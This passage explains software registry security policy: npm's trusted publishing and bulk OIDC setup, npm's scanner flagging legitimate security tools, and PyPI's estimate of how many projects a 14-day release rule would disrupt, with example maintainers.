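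Trusted publishing was not yet a practical alternative for everyone, because maintainers had to set it up separately for each package on npm's website and couldn't use it for a new package's first release. In February 2026, npm added a way to set up many packages at once, according to Socket's *npm introduces minimumReleaseAge and bulk OIDC configuration* (2026). If this had come before the revocation, many maintainers could have switched without interruption.

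Legitimate security tools can look malicious to npm's scanner, so their developers now have to declare what the software does and include the same declaration in every later version. OpenSourceMalware, which publishes such tools, points out that attackers won't fill in the form.

A registry can estimate how disruptive a change would be before making it. According to Robert, PyPI examined its 15,000 most downloaded projects and found that the 14-day rule would cause problems for 56 of them. Requiring everyone to use staged publishing would be much harder, because somebody has to approve every release. Ines would do that work unpaid for her date library, while Karim's employer would get safer updates without changing anything.
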